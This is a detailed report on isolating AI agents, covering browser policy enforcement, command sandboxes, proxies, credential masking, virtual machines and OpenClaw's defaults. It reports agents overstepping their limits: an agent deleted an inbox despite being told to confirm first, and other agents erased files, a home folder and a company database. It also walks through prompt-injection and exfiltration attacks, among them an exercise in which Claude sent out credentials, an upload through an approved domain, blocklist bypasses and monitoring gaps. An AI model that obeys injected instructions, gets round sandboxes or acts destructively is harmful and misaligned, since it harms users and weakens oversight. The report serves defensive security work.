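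To test the enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker had complete control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, a website for managing software projects. The attacks included deleting a project and stealing access tokens. The active policies allowed the agent only to read and write issues, which are discussion threads about a project, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

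This is good evidence that the enforcement works, because it didn't depend on a model resisting the attacks. But every attack needed a forbidden action. As Meng and colleagues acknowledge, ceLLMate doesn't check what a permitted comment contains or where the content came from. It therefore wouldn't prevent the typical SOPBench leak, which occurs in a comment the user asked the agent to write.

The extension made a series of page loads 7.25% slower with 100 entries in the sitemap and 15% slower with 300, which would hardly be noticeable next to the time the model takes. The extra work for websites is a bigger drawback. Meng and colleagues wrote a sitemap for 51 GitLab functions by hand, and it would need updating whenever those functions changed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that the approach burdens web developers and fails if the policies are wrong. Meng and colleagues reply that developers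 already write similar files, such as content security policies, and that a missing or faulty sitemap leaves users no worse off than they are now. But content security policies often leave something out, so the comparison isn't entirely reassuring.

### Labels inside a page

Zverev and colleagues would require websites to do even more. They argue that the origin is the wrong unit because one page can hold a shop's own text, a stranger's review and the customer's card details. In their system, SPIDES, the user lists the websites they trust, and those websites label the parts of each page. One label shows whether the website vouches for the text, and another shows who may read it.

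On a page selling headphones, for example, the agent reads the name and price but sees placeholders in place of the review and the saved card number. It can have an isolated model with no tools process the hidden text, in which case the result also stays hidden, or it can reveal the text to itself. After it reveals a review, SPIDES requires the user to approve any action that could use their account, because the review may have influenced the agent.

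SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks with all five models and completed 67.1–86.1% of ordinary tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol it completed 86%, compared with about 91% for an unprotected agent. It cost $0.37–1.42 per task to run, compared with $0.17–0.66 for an unprotected agent. It asked for an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, about eight times as many as SOPGuard.

The perfect score depends on correct labels, which Zverev and colleagues supplied for their imitation websites. They argue that labelling real websites would add little work because developers already provide similar information for accessibility. Until a trusted website adds labels, SPIDES treats everything on it as trustworthy and public, so a hostile review would reach the agent like any other text.

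### Leaving the decision to a person or a model

Useful tasks often cross websites. Of the 56 ordinary tasks that Zverev and colleagues wrote, 22 did. Wang and colleagues say this is why SOPGuard asks the user instead of blocking every transfer. Someone may well want an agent to send their shipping address from a shop to a friend on Discord.

Asking users helps only if they read the question. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier research which found that people did not reliably notice or act on security warnings, and that frequent prompts led to less secure behaviour. Trail of Bits expects a similar problem if users are shown everything that enters the conversation, because people would accept long documents without reading them. That would make the review "security theater", though it thinks previews could work for short texts.

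Wang and colleagues' best answer is to request approval rarely, which is why SOPGuard is designed to identify the actual source of each text. In the test by Zverev and colleagues, it requested an average of 0.22 approvals per completed task, or about one every four or five tasks. At that rate, a user might still read the requests. But the rate is low partly because SOPGuard misses many harmful actions, and it would be higher for someone who mostly uses the agent to move information between websites.

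Chrome avoids many questions by having software decide which websites are relevant. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point out that it is unclear how Chrome makes this decision and how well it withstands malicious input. On the second point, Parker says that neither the gating function nor the critic is exposed to untrusted web content.

That protects the decision from a hostile page but not from an ordinary mistake. Chrome uses a variant of the critic to judge new origins, so a model still makes the decision, and some requests give it little information to work with. If a user asks an agent to sort out a holiday, the airline, the hotel, the calendar, the mailbox and the bank could all be relevant. Even if every one of them were properly approved, a prompt injection on the hotel's page could then reach the user's calendar, email and bank account.

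ceLLMate avoids this by rejecting vague requests. An agent told to buy a coffee maker gets no permissions at all until the user names a shop. That is safer, but many people would find it irritating, since choosing the shop is part of what they wanted the agent to do.

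## What takes the browser's place when an assistant runs on the user's computer?

When an assistant runs on the user's computer, a virtual machine or a sandbox built from the operating system's controls takes the browser's place. Either can keep the assistant's commands away from private files and unapproved websites. But many of these sandboxes cover only part of a session, and built-in tools and plug-ins run outside them. Data can also leave through a website that the sandbox's owner has approved, even when the sandbox works as designed.

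### Limits on files

When a developer asks Claude Code to run a project's tests, the command starts a program, which may start dozens more. Without a sandbox, each of them can do whatever the developer can do on that computer. The text of the command shows little about what these programs will do, and lists of forbidden commands are easy to get around. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes ShellSieve, a tool that uses a language model to search for gaps in such lists. Its developers tested 1,709 lists from GitHub, and between 69.0% and 98.6% had gaps, depending on the type of bypass.

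Claude Code's sandbox instead relies on the operating system, which checks each request for a file while programs run. On a Mac it uses Seatbelt, which comes with macOS. On Linux it uses bubblewrap, a tool that starts a program with a restricted view of the disk. The limits also apply to every program that a sandboxed program starts, so a test can't avoid them by launching another program.

According to Anthropic's current documentation, sandboxed commands can by default change files only in the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost everything on the computer, including files where other programs keep passwords and keys. This broad access is convenient because compilers and similar tools need files from many parts of the disk, but users have to block access to sensitive files themselves.

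The project folder is writable except for a few protected files, including Claude Code's own settings and the scripts that a command window runs when it opens. A command that could edit the settings could give itself more permissions or add a program that Claude Code would later start outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's sandbox is off until the user turns it on, and on Windows it works only if Claude Code runs inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem. If a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. Another setting makes it exit instead, which seems safer for anyone who depends on the protection.

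Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, has stricter defaults. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its local sandbox is on by default, limits writing to the current workspace and blocks network access. Codex also uses Seatbelt and bubblewrap, and has a separate sandbox for Windows. OpenAI's *Permissions* says that on a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if Seatbelt can't enforce the selected rules. Users can also define a profile that stops commands from reading files outside the workspace, except those that common tools need.

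### Network traffic through a proxy

A sandboxed command in Claude Code has no direct route to the internet. On Linux, the command runs in its own network namespace, a set of network connections separate from the computer's real ones. On a Mac, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that forwards traffic. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the agent's commands can't change it.

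A request to download a software library, for example, goes through these steps:

1. The command asks the proxy to connect to the library's website.
2. The proxy compares the host name with a list of allowed domains, which starts empty, and a list of forbidden ones.
3. If the name is on neither list, Claude Code normally asks the user. (In one mode, a classifier decides instead.)
4. The proxy looks up the address behind an approved name. If the name leads only to the user's own machine, the proxy refuses, because programs on a computer often trust requests that come from the same computer.
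5. Otherwise, the proxy makes the connection.

Programs that ignore the proxy settings, including most database clients, can't connect even to approved hosts. A developer who needs such a program can exempt it from the sandbox, but it then runs with the developer's full access.

The proxy also checks only the name of the destination. By default it doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't distinguish a download from data theft. The program inside the sandbox supplies the name, and Anthropic warns that hostile code might be able to use an approved name to reach a different host. A company worried about this can substitute its own proxy that decrypts and inspects all traffic.

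Codex users can easily get less protection than they expect. Network access for commands and the proxy that limits it to certain domains are separate settings, both off by default, so turning on only the first gives commands unrestricted access. *Running Codex safely* describes a stricter policy for OpenAI's own staff, which permits expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

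Limits on files and limits on the network depend on each other, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains. If the network is open, a hijacked agent can send out any file it can read, such as the keys that log a developer in to other computers. If the network is closed but the agent can write anywhere, it can change a system file so that a program outside the sandbox later sends the files.

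### Credentials the agent can use but not read

Agents often need credentials for tasks such as publishing code or querying a cloud service. Blocking access to the credential file protects the credentials but also prevents the agent from doing these tasks. Claude Code therefore offers a second option, called masking.

If a user masks a GitHub access token, a sandboxed command receives a meaningless placeholder and puts that in its request. The proxy then decrypts the request and, if the user has approved the destination for this token, replaces the placeholder with the real value. GitHub receives a valid request, but the token never enters the sandbox. If the agent sends the placeholder to an attacker, the attacker gets nothing useful.

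Masking prevents theft of the token but not its misuse, because an agent that can't read the token can still do anything the token permits on GitHub, including deleting a project. In that respect the agent remains a confused deputy, like an agent in a browser logged in to many accounts.

The feature also has practical limits. The proxy has to decrypt traffic, and the setting for that is experimental. On a Mac, Claude Code blocks a masked file altogether, so tools that need it to log in stop working. Claude Code also has no built-in list of sensitive files, so it protects only those the user or an administrator has named.

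Agents on remote servers can go further in protecting credentials. Claude Code's web version uses a proxy for Git, the system developers use to store and share versions of their code. The sandbox contains only a limited credential for that proxy. The proxy checks what the agent is trying to do, such as whether it is sending code to the permitted branch, before adding the real token. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's software and removes them before the agent starts. This is simpler and safer, but the agent can't use any service that needs those secrets.

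### A virtual machine instead of a sandboxed command

Anthropic chose a virtual machine for Cowork because it wanted a boundary that didn't depend on the user's judgement. A programmer can often tell whether a command is dangerous, but someone preparing a sales report usually can't.

In the first version of Cowork, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, including the loop that sends messages to the model and carries out its tool calls. No program outside the virtual machine had the authority to exempt a command from isolation. This removed a weakness that Claude Code still has. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command, and if a command fails, the model can request to run it again without the sandbox. A convincing prompt injection or a careless click can therefore let a command run outside the sandbox.

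That design was unreliable, however. When the virtual machine failed to start, Cowork stopped working and couldn't help the user find the problem. Anthropic moved the loop onto the host and left only code execution in the virtual machine. It also moved local plug-in servers to the host, partly because some of them need to reach other programs on the host.

The virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs, which is why Anthropic says moving the loop to the host had little effect on security. But the virtual machine doesn't restrict everything the agent does. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* lists reading and writing files in connected folders, fetching web pages and running local plug-in servers among the activities that now take place on the host. The application's permission checks, rather than the hypervisor, control these activities, so a flaw in those checks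 would matter more than it did in the first version.

The virtual machine still has clear advantages for running code. Anthropic counts six main isolation mechanisms. Two of them operate outside the virtual machine's kernel, so they would hold even if a program gained complete control of everything inside. Users can also connect a folder as read-only, or let the agent change files but not delete them.

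Companies can put other agents in virtual machines too. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation for Claude Code, but the hardest to set up. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends virtual machines for code that agents write, and separate environments for users who must not share data.

| | Claude Code's command sandbox | Codex on the user's computer | Cowork on the user's computer |
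|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary around commands | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Seatbelt, bubblewrap or a Windows sandbox | Virtual machine with its own kernel |
| On by default | No | Yes | Yes |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders | Workspace and temporary folders | Virtual machine and folders the user connects |
| Network | Blocked, but asks about new domains | Off, but can ask for access | Filtered under the organisation's policy |
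| Outside the boundary | Built-in file and web tools, plug-in servers, control of the screen | Connectors, plug-in servers, control of the browser and screen | File tools, web fetches, local plug-in servers |

Cowork now runs mostly on Anthropic's servers. On the Pro and Max plans, sold mainly to individuals, the only tasks that still run on the user's device are those started there before October 6, 2026. Each cloud session gets its own temporary sandbox, and all its traffic passes through a proxy that the agent can't change. Access tokens for connected services never enter the sandbox.

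According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, a cloud session can still use the user's local files, local plug-in servers, browser and screen through Anthropic's desktop app, as long as the app is open. The app gives the agent access only to files in folders the user has connected, and any file the agent opens this way goes to Anthropic's servers.

A local sandbox doesn't keep files from the model's provider. When Claude Code reads a file, it sends the contents to Anthropic or another company that hosts the model.

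### The parts of a session that no sandbox covers

Claude Code's sandbox applies only to commands, though most users would probably expect a sandbox to apply to everything an agent does. If a user blocks a file for sandboxed commands, Claude's built-in tool for reading files can still open it. The list of allowed domains also doesn't limit the built-in tool for fetching web pages.

Claude Code checks permission rules before it runs these tools. Anthropic reasons that a rule about a path or domain is enough to control them because they can't start arbitrary programs. A permission rule that forbids reading a file applies to both these tools and sandboxed commands. The sandbox's own settings don't apply to these tools, so a user who blocks the file only there may wrongly believe it is safe.

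Plug-in servers are a bigger gap in the isolation. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give an assistant extra tools, such as a connection to a company's database. Claude Code runs a local MCP server as a separate program with the user's full access. Hooks, which are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session, get the same access.

A careful user can inspect a local server's code and keep using the same version, but the operator of a remote server can change what the server does at any time after the user approves it. Anthropic advises users to treat any server outside its reviewed directory as untrusted and to try it first with made-up data.

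Codex has similar gaps. Its permission profiles apply to commands on the user's machine, whereas connectors, MCP servers and control of the browser or screen have their own settings. Commands the user has approved to run outside the sandbox are also exempt. By default, Codex searches pages that OpenAI has already indexed instead of visiting live ones. This makes it harder for an attacker to plant instructions but doesn't make the results trustworthy.

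The remedy is to isolate the whole agent. Anthropic publishes a tool, still in beta, that applies the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to Claude Code itself, including its file tools, hooks and MCP servers. Containers and virtual machines can also isolate the whole agent. Anthropic considers the command sandbox insufficient on its own for unsupervised work.

Files that leave a sandbox can also cause problems. Pillar Security found that trusted programs outside the sandbox may act on files an agent has written, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

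### Tracing the stolen credentials

In Anthropic's February 2026 exercise, an employee was tricked into pasting a prompt into Claude. Among routine set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read a file of login details for Amazon's cloud service, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs.

For the theft to work, Claude had to be able to read the file and the data had to reach the attacker. The table shows what would happen under four settings.

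| Isolation | Can the agent read the credentials? | Can it reach the attacker's address? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | The attacker gets the credentials |
| Files only | No | Yes | The credentials are safe, but other files may leak |
| Network only | Yes | No | The attacker gets nothing, but the credentials may enter the conversation |
| Files and network | No | No | The theft fails at both points |

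Only the first result comes from the exercise. The other three follow from how the limits work, provided the limits cover the agent's built-in tools as well as its commands.

File isolation alone protects the secret only if someone has blocked every copy of it. If a developer had also pasted the same key into a settings file in the project, Claude could read it there and send it out. The attacker could also ask for the project's source code, which Claude needs for its work.

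If only the network is isolated, the request to the attacker's address fails whatever data it contains. But if the credentials appear in a command's output, the harness sends them to the model's provider with the rest of the conversation. An agent that can write anywhere might also leave instructions in a file that another program later runs with full network access.

When it is on, Claude Code's command sandbox comes closest to the network-only setting in this case. It lets commands read the credential file by default but blocks connections to unapproved addresses. It also limits file writes, which makes it harder for an agent to get a program outside the sandbox to send the data.

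However, when a command tries to reach a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission. Here the employee who had just pasted in the prompt, believing it was routine, would be the one asked, and they might well say yes. A stricter setting would protect the employee much better by refusing, without asking, any domain that isn't on the allowed list.

### Why the model-side defences saw nothing wrong

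Anthropic's classifiers can detect an instruction hidden in a web page because the user never asked for it. But in the exercise, the harmful instruction was part of the user's own request, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same instructions would have followed them too.

A check that gave less weight to the user's wishes might have caught the theft. OpenAI offers one for Codex, a second agent that reviews actions needing approval, such as a blocked network request. It looks specifically for attempts to find credentials or send data out. But the policy allows some high-risk actions when the user has given enough authorisation, and the employee had apparently authorised this one. Refusing every transfer of credentials would be safer but would also stop legitimate work, such as setting up a new server.

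The 25 runs show that Claude's compliance was not a chance result, but they all used the same prompt, so they provide little evidence of how often attacks through users succeed in general.

After the exercise, Anthropic's staff posted the working prompt in the company's chat system to discuss it. Someone then pointed out that some internal agents read that system, and the staff added a distinctive piece of text to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked it up.

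### Code that ran before the user agreed to it

When a developer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported several vulnerabilities in Claude Code, three of which let a project run code before the developer had answered.

In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's proposed changes, and the project contained a settings file that defined a hook. Claude Code read the settings while starting up and ran the hook before asking whether the developer trusted the project, so the attacker's code would have run even if the developer answered no.

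Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs anything in the project's configuration. Anthropic recommends treating a newly opened project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet, even though its files are already on the computer.

Rashidi checked two vulnerabilities from this period in the US government's vulnerability database. The first, which affected versions before 1.0.111, let an untrusted project run code and scored 8.8 out of 10 for severity. The second, which scored 7.5, let a malicious project steal data, including the keys customers use to pay for Anthropic's models. Anthropic fixed it in version 2.0.65.

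The command sandbox would not have stopped a malicious hook, because hooks run outside it. A container around all of Claude Code would have confined the hook to whatever the container could reach.

Once a developer has agreed to trust a project's folder, the project's settings can also weaken the sandbox, for example by listing commands that should run outside the sandbox. These entries apply by default, but companies and individual developers can configure recent versions of Claude Code to ignore them.

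Several products had flaws like these. The hacking contest Pwn2Own added a category for coding agents at its 2026 Berlin event, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. The rules excluded attacks that only manipulated the model or that needed an unsafe mode. Rashidi reports that contestants still demonstrated vulnerabilities in all three, although several attempts against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the makers already knew about.

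### Data that left through an approved domain

Cowork's virtual machine had a list of allowed domains, which had to include Anthropic's because the product can't work without contacting the company's servers. An outside researcher found that an attacker could use that domain to steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the folder the user had connected. The file contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the key to upload them to the attacker's account on Anthropic's file-storage service. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's address was on the list.

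The isolation worked, in that Claude didn't leave the virtual machine, read a forbidden file or contact a forbidden address. The flaw was in the list of allowed addresses, which Anthropic had thought of as a set of safe destinations. Allowing Anthropic's own address for conversations with the model had also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic's engineers now recommend treating each entry as permission to use every function available at that address.

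Anthropic's fix was a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that intercepts all traffic to the company's address. It forwards only requests that carry the token Cowork issued to that session, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere.

The proxy has to be inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer. The drawback is presumably that a program with full control of the virtual machine might be able to interfere with the proxy.

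The fix also covers only one address. A user who allows GitHub so that an agent can download code also gives the agent access to a site where anyone can publish text. Anthropic warns that allowing such broad domains can let data out, and it makes the user responsible for choosing trustworthy ones, but even a trustworthy company may run a service where strangers have accounts.

A more precise filter would check what each request does, as the Git proxy for Claude Code's web version does by checking the branch. But someone has to write those checks for every service, much as ceLLMate needs a sitemap for every website. For most domains, the practical choice is still to allow everything or nothing.

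Anthropic's broader lesson from its incidents is that mature components, such as the hypervisor, have been dependable, while the filter it built itself failed. This rests on a handful of cases at one company, but it fits the general experience that software gets safer after years of attack. Network filters can also have ordinary software flaws. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported such flaws in Vercel's sandbox, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reported them in Claude Code's.

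### What a company's security team can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers to continuously check running programs and file changes for signs of an attack. When Anthropic offered Cowork to large customers, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what the agent was doing.

The virtual machine isolates the agent's code from the host, which also prevents the host's monitoring software from inspecting that code. In endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, the virtual machine appears as one large process whose contents are hidden. If an agent ran malware there, the software might never raise its usual alert.

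Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs from Cowork, but acknowledges that reading them afterwards isn't the same as live monitoring. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* stated that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or in the Compliance API, which companies use to retrieve records of their employees' use of Claude. The current version says that the Compliance API includes this activity.

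Moving sessions to the cloud doesn't restore live monitoring, because the customer can't install anything on the cloud computers. But EDR software can presumably still observe commands run in an operating-system sandbox, since they run as ordinary processes on the host.

Codex can also send records, including approval decisions and the results of tool calls, to a company's own monitoring system. OpenAI leaves this off by default, and even when it is on, Codex removes the text of prompts unless the company chooses to keep it. That protects employees' privacy, but in a case like the February exercise the prompt would be the most useful evidence.

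## What is lost when the sandbox is switched off?

Switching off an agent's sandbox removes the limit that still holds when the model makes a mistake and nobody is watching. A wrong command or a prompt injection can then affect any file, program or account the user can reach from that computer. The risk may be small on a machine with nothing valuable on it. On a personal computer, people usually rely on approval prompts and automated reviewers instead, but both let some harmful actions through.

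### Why people loosen the limits

A strict sandbox blocks a lot of legitimate work. The open-source assistant OpenClaw has an optional sandbox, which normally runs as a container with no network connection. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* warns that installing packages will therefore fail. To install one from inside the container, the user has to open the network, make the container's system files writable and run the installation as root, the account that controls everything in the container. The user can instead build a container that already includes the packages, but that takes more time and some expertise.

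Sandboxing also makes it harder for the assistant to work with files and accounts. By default, OpenClaw's sandbox has its own workspace and no access to the folder where the assistant normally works, so users have to share existing documents before it can help with them. An isolated browser keeps the assistant out of the user's accounts, even when a task needs them.

In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) asked 33 current and former users of sandboxes for coding agents what they found difficult. Eight named setting up their tools and logins again, eight named networking, and seven said sharing files with the sandbox was hard or slow. But nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

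Interruptions are another reason. When Anthropic launched Claude Code, the agent could read files freely but had to ask permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. A programmer who has to answer a question every minute or so will soon look for a way to stop the questions.

### What each kind of relaxation removes

Some products, including OpenClaw and Claude Code, leave the sandbox off until the user turns it on. A user who never opens the settings therefore runs the assistant with looser limits without having chosen to.

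The sandbox can leave gaps even when it is switched on. OpenClaw has a mode that isolates group chats and other secondary conversations but runs the operator's main conversation on the host. The developers' shortest example for enabling the sandbox uses this mode. The mode protects the operator from other people in a group chat, but the agent may well read the operator's email in the main conversation, outside the sandbox.

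Users can also share extra folders with the sandbox. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises against sharing anything as broad as the home folder, because it contains sensitive files such as OpenClaw's own settings. OpenClaw blocks the sharing of several folders where other programs keep passwords and keys, and users can't turn this block off.

Full-access modes remove approvals. An OpenClaw agent can request lasting changes to the assistant's configuration. In a restricted session, a person has to approve them, but in Full Access, which appears to be the default, OpenClaw makes any permitted change without approval.

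OpenClaw offers three browser profiles, and each step towards convenience removes a check. The default is an isolated browser. The second profile connects to the user's own Chrome, with all its logins, and Chrome displays a warning that somebody at the computer has to accept. The third connects to the same Chrome through an extension, which avoids the warning, so the user can start a task from a phone with nobody at the computer. The developers recommend the third profile for this use. They also warn, in OpenClaw's *Browser control*, that an agent attached to an existing Chrome session "can act as you" wherever that profile has access.

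| What the user relaxes | Limit that disappears | Harm it had prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox off | Restrictions on the files and addresses a command can reach | A mistaken or injected command deletes personal files or sends them to a stranger |
| Approvals skipped | A person's chance to refuse one particular action | The agent sends, buys or deletes something in an account it may legitimately use |
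| Full access to settings | Approval for lasting changes to the assistant | One bad instruction still affects the assistant in later sessions |
| Home folder shared with the sandbox | Separation between one project and the rest of the disk | A routine task damages unrelated documents |
| Network opened inside the sandbox | Egress control | A hijacked agent sends out the files it is working on |
| Logged-in browser reused | Separation between the agent and the user's accounts | A hostile page gets the agent to act as the user in a mailbox or a bank |

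Relaxing one sandbox restriction can make earlier relaxations riskier. If a user shares the home folder and later opens the network to install a package, the agent can also send out the files in that folder.

### OpenClaw's defaults and the case for them

OpenClaw's developers say that sandboxing is off by default and that commands run on the host without prompting the user. They describe the default setup as a personal assistant for "one trusted operator". In OpenClaw's security guide, they call the lack of prompts "intentional UX [user experience], not a vulnerability by itself".

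This argument has some merit. A computer's command window also runs whatever its owner types, with the owner's full access, and people don't generally consider that a security flaw. Many of the people who send reports to the project assume that several users who don't trust each other share one assistant. OpenClaw's developers never promised to protect such users from one another, and they recommend a separate installation for each person or group.

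Other defaults are cautious. A central program called the gateway holds the assistant's connections and credentials. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, it normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. On most chat services, an unknown person who sends the assistant a direct message receives a pairing code, and the assistant ignores the message until the operator approves the sender.

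The sandbox is also fairly strict once it is on, as the trouble with installing packages shows. If a task explicitly requires a sandbox and none is available, OpenClaw stops instead of running the command on the host.

### Why trusting the operator isn't enough

A command window runs only what its owner types. An agent also reads email, web pages and attachments written by other people, and that text can influence which commands it runs next, even if the operator is entirely trustworthy.

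OpenClaw's developers also warn in *Prompt injection* that hostile instructions can arrive in anything the assistant reads, even if only the operator can send it messages. Pairing codes and the local-only gateway control who can talk to the assistant, so they don't protect against hostile instructions in an email that the operator asks it to summarise.

In May 2026, OpenClaw fixed a flaw involving changes that the model could make to the assistant's saved settings. *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), an entry in the public vulnerability database OSV, rates the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner could start the process, because the model "is not a trusted principal". So OpenClaw's developers trust the operator but not the model, yet by default they let the model run commands with the operator's access.

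Their security guide also sensibly advises users to assume that someone can manipulate the model and to limit the resulting damage, but the default settings don't follow this advice.

The trust model also affects what the project counts as a vulnerability. The developers usually close a report about prompt injection without action unless the attack gets past a login check, a policy or a sandbox. This is consistent, because when no sandbox is running, a hijacked agent can delete the user's files without getting past any of these protections. But as a result, a list of OpenClaw's published vulnerabilities leaves out one of the main ways its users could lose data.

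The best argument OpenClaw's developers give for the default is that current models resist prompt injection well. They cite a public contest from 2026 with 272,000 attacks in 41 scenarios, in which attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user, so the rate for harmful actions alone is at least as high and probably higher. In the Gray Swan test described earlier, attackers succeeded against the same Claude model in 4.7% of single attempts. The developers add that people who adapt their attacks have beaten state-of-the-art defences more than 80% of the time, and they recommend hard limits to prevent any damage the user couldn't accept.

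Operators also install OpenClaw add-ons, called skills, that other people publish on a public marketplace. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*, reported in June that criminals had used the marketplace to distribute malware, including two programs that steal passwords and other data from Macs. In a sandbox with no network and no access to the home folder, such a program would have little to steal and no way to send it out. On an unprotected host, it can search anything the user can open.

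Plug-ins, which extend the gateway, are riskier because they run inside it, where a sandbox for commands doesn't apply. OpenClaw used to scan a new plug-in's code and block it if the scan found a critical problem. The current version instead warns the user before installing a plug-in from an unfamiliar source.

### How many installations strangers could reach

Early in 2026, many people put OpenClaw's control panel on the public internet. This usually requires changing a default setting, although OpenClaw's container images accept outside connections from the start. Exposing the panel is a separate mistake from running without a sandbox, but each makes the other worse, because a stranger who gets into the panel can give the assistant orders, and without a sandbox the assistant carries them out on the host.

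Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* gives one of the first counts of OpenClaw installations exposed online. Censys, which continuously scans the internet, saw the number grow from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week. It found them by their web page titles, which at the time used the project's earlier names, Moltbot and Clawdbot. Most still asked for an access token, so a stranger could reach the login page of an exposed installation but not necessarily get in.

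SecurityScorecard, another security company, then reported a higher count of 40,214 exposed OpenClaw installations at 28,663 internet addresses (Infosecurity Magazine, *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*). It flagged 12,812 of these installations as open to remote code execution, meaning that an attacker could run commands on the machine (SiliconANGLE, 2026). It also linked 549 installations to earlier breaches, but this doesn't show that OpenClaw caused them.

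The totals changed quickly, partly because SecurityScorecard was updating its count every 15 minutes, according to its report *How exposed OpenClaw deployments turn agentic AI into an attack surface*. Later figures come from CyberDesserts's *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) and ClawBeat's *Companies are building with AI* (2026), an automatically written summary of an Axios report.

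| Date in 2026 | Count | Data from | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 31 | 21,639 | Censys | Titles of control-panel pages |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard | Internet-wide scan for control panels |
| Later in February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, cited by CyberDesserts | Same live scan, at its peak |
| March 31 | 63,070 | Censys, queried by CyberDesserts | Software's characteristic responses on four ports |
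| October | More than 54,000 | Censys, cited by ClawBeat | Control panels |

CyberDesserts calculates that the number of open panels fell by about 53% between February and the end of March. Many operators probably closed their panels after the publicity, but the exact size of the fall is uncertain because the two figures come from different companies. The January and March counts both use Censys data but different searches, so they don't show that the number tripled.

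Closing the panel also doesn't change what the assistant itself can access. CyberDesserts found database services on thousands of the machines in the March count, though it couldn't tell whether they held real data. About half of the machines were on the cloud platforms of Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. An attacker may find fewer personal files on a rented server like these than on a laptop, but still gets access to any accounts the owner has connected.

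### Losses without an attacker

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, connected OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox instead. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes her: "I couldn't stop it from my phone." She had to run to the Mac mini running the agent.

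Yue had first tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it behaved well, but her real inbox was much larger. When a conversation grows too long for the model, the harness replaces older messages with a summary, in a step called compaction. Yue said the agent lost her instruction during compaction, according to AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue*.

A sandbox around the Mac mini would not have saved the emails, because they were in an online account that the agent had permission to change. Limiting the agent to reading and labeling messages would have prevented the deletions. An approval rule in the harness would also have prevented them, because compaction affects only the text that the model receives, which included Yue's rule.

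Other losses happened on the user's own disk, where a sandbox is more useful. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reported in September that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to junctions, which are links that make a folder stored elsewhere look like part of the current one. An agent that deletes through a junction can remove files far from the folder it is cleaning up. An operating-system sandbox should block such a deletion because it checks each file's actual location, but Claude Code's sandbox works on Windows only inside Microsoft's Linux subsystem.

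A month earlier, Claude deleted a developer's 700 GB home folder during a test of protections against deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the loss to a "variable collision", which generally means that two parts of a program used the same name for different things. It adds that an automatic switch to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have contributed. On a temporary virtual machine, the test would have exposed the same failure without deleting the developer's home folder.

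Restricting an agent's access to the local disk doesn't protect a remote system if the agent holds working credentials for it. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) describes an agent in the programming tool Cursor that erased a company's database in nine seconds. To prevent such a loss, the company would need to give the agent an account that can't delete the database, or keep backups that the agent can't reach.

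Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. That is too many to dismiss as isolated incidents, but a collection of bad outcomes can't show how often agents go wrong. Cyera also sells data-security products, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

### Can approvals replace isolation?

Many people who run an agent without a sandbox rely on the agent asking for approval before it acts. Anthropic has published three relevant figures, each measuring something different.

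Anthropic found in usage data for Claude Code that users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone is not evidence of carelessness, because users could have read every prompt and refused exactly the 7% of requests that were unwanted. They could also have hardly read the prompts at all. But Anthropic also reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch, and that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them.

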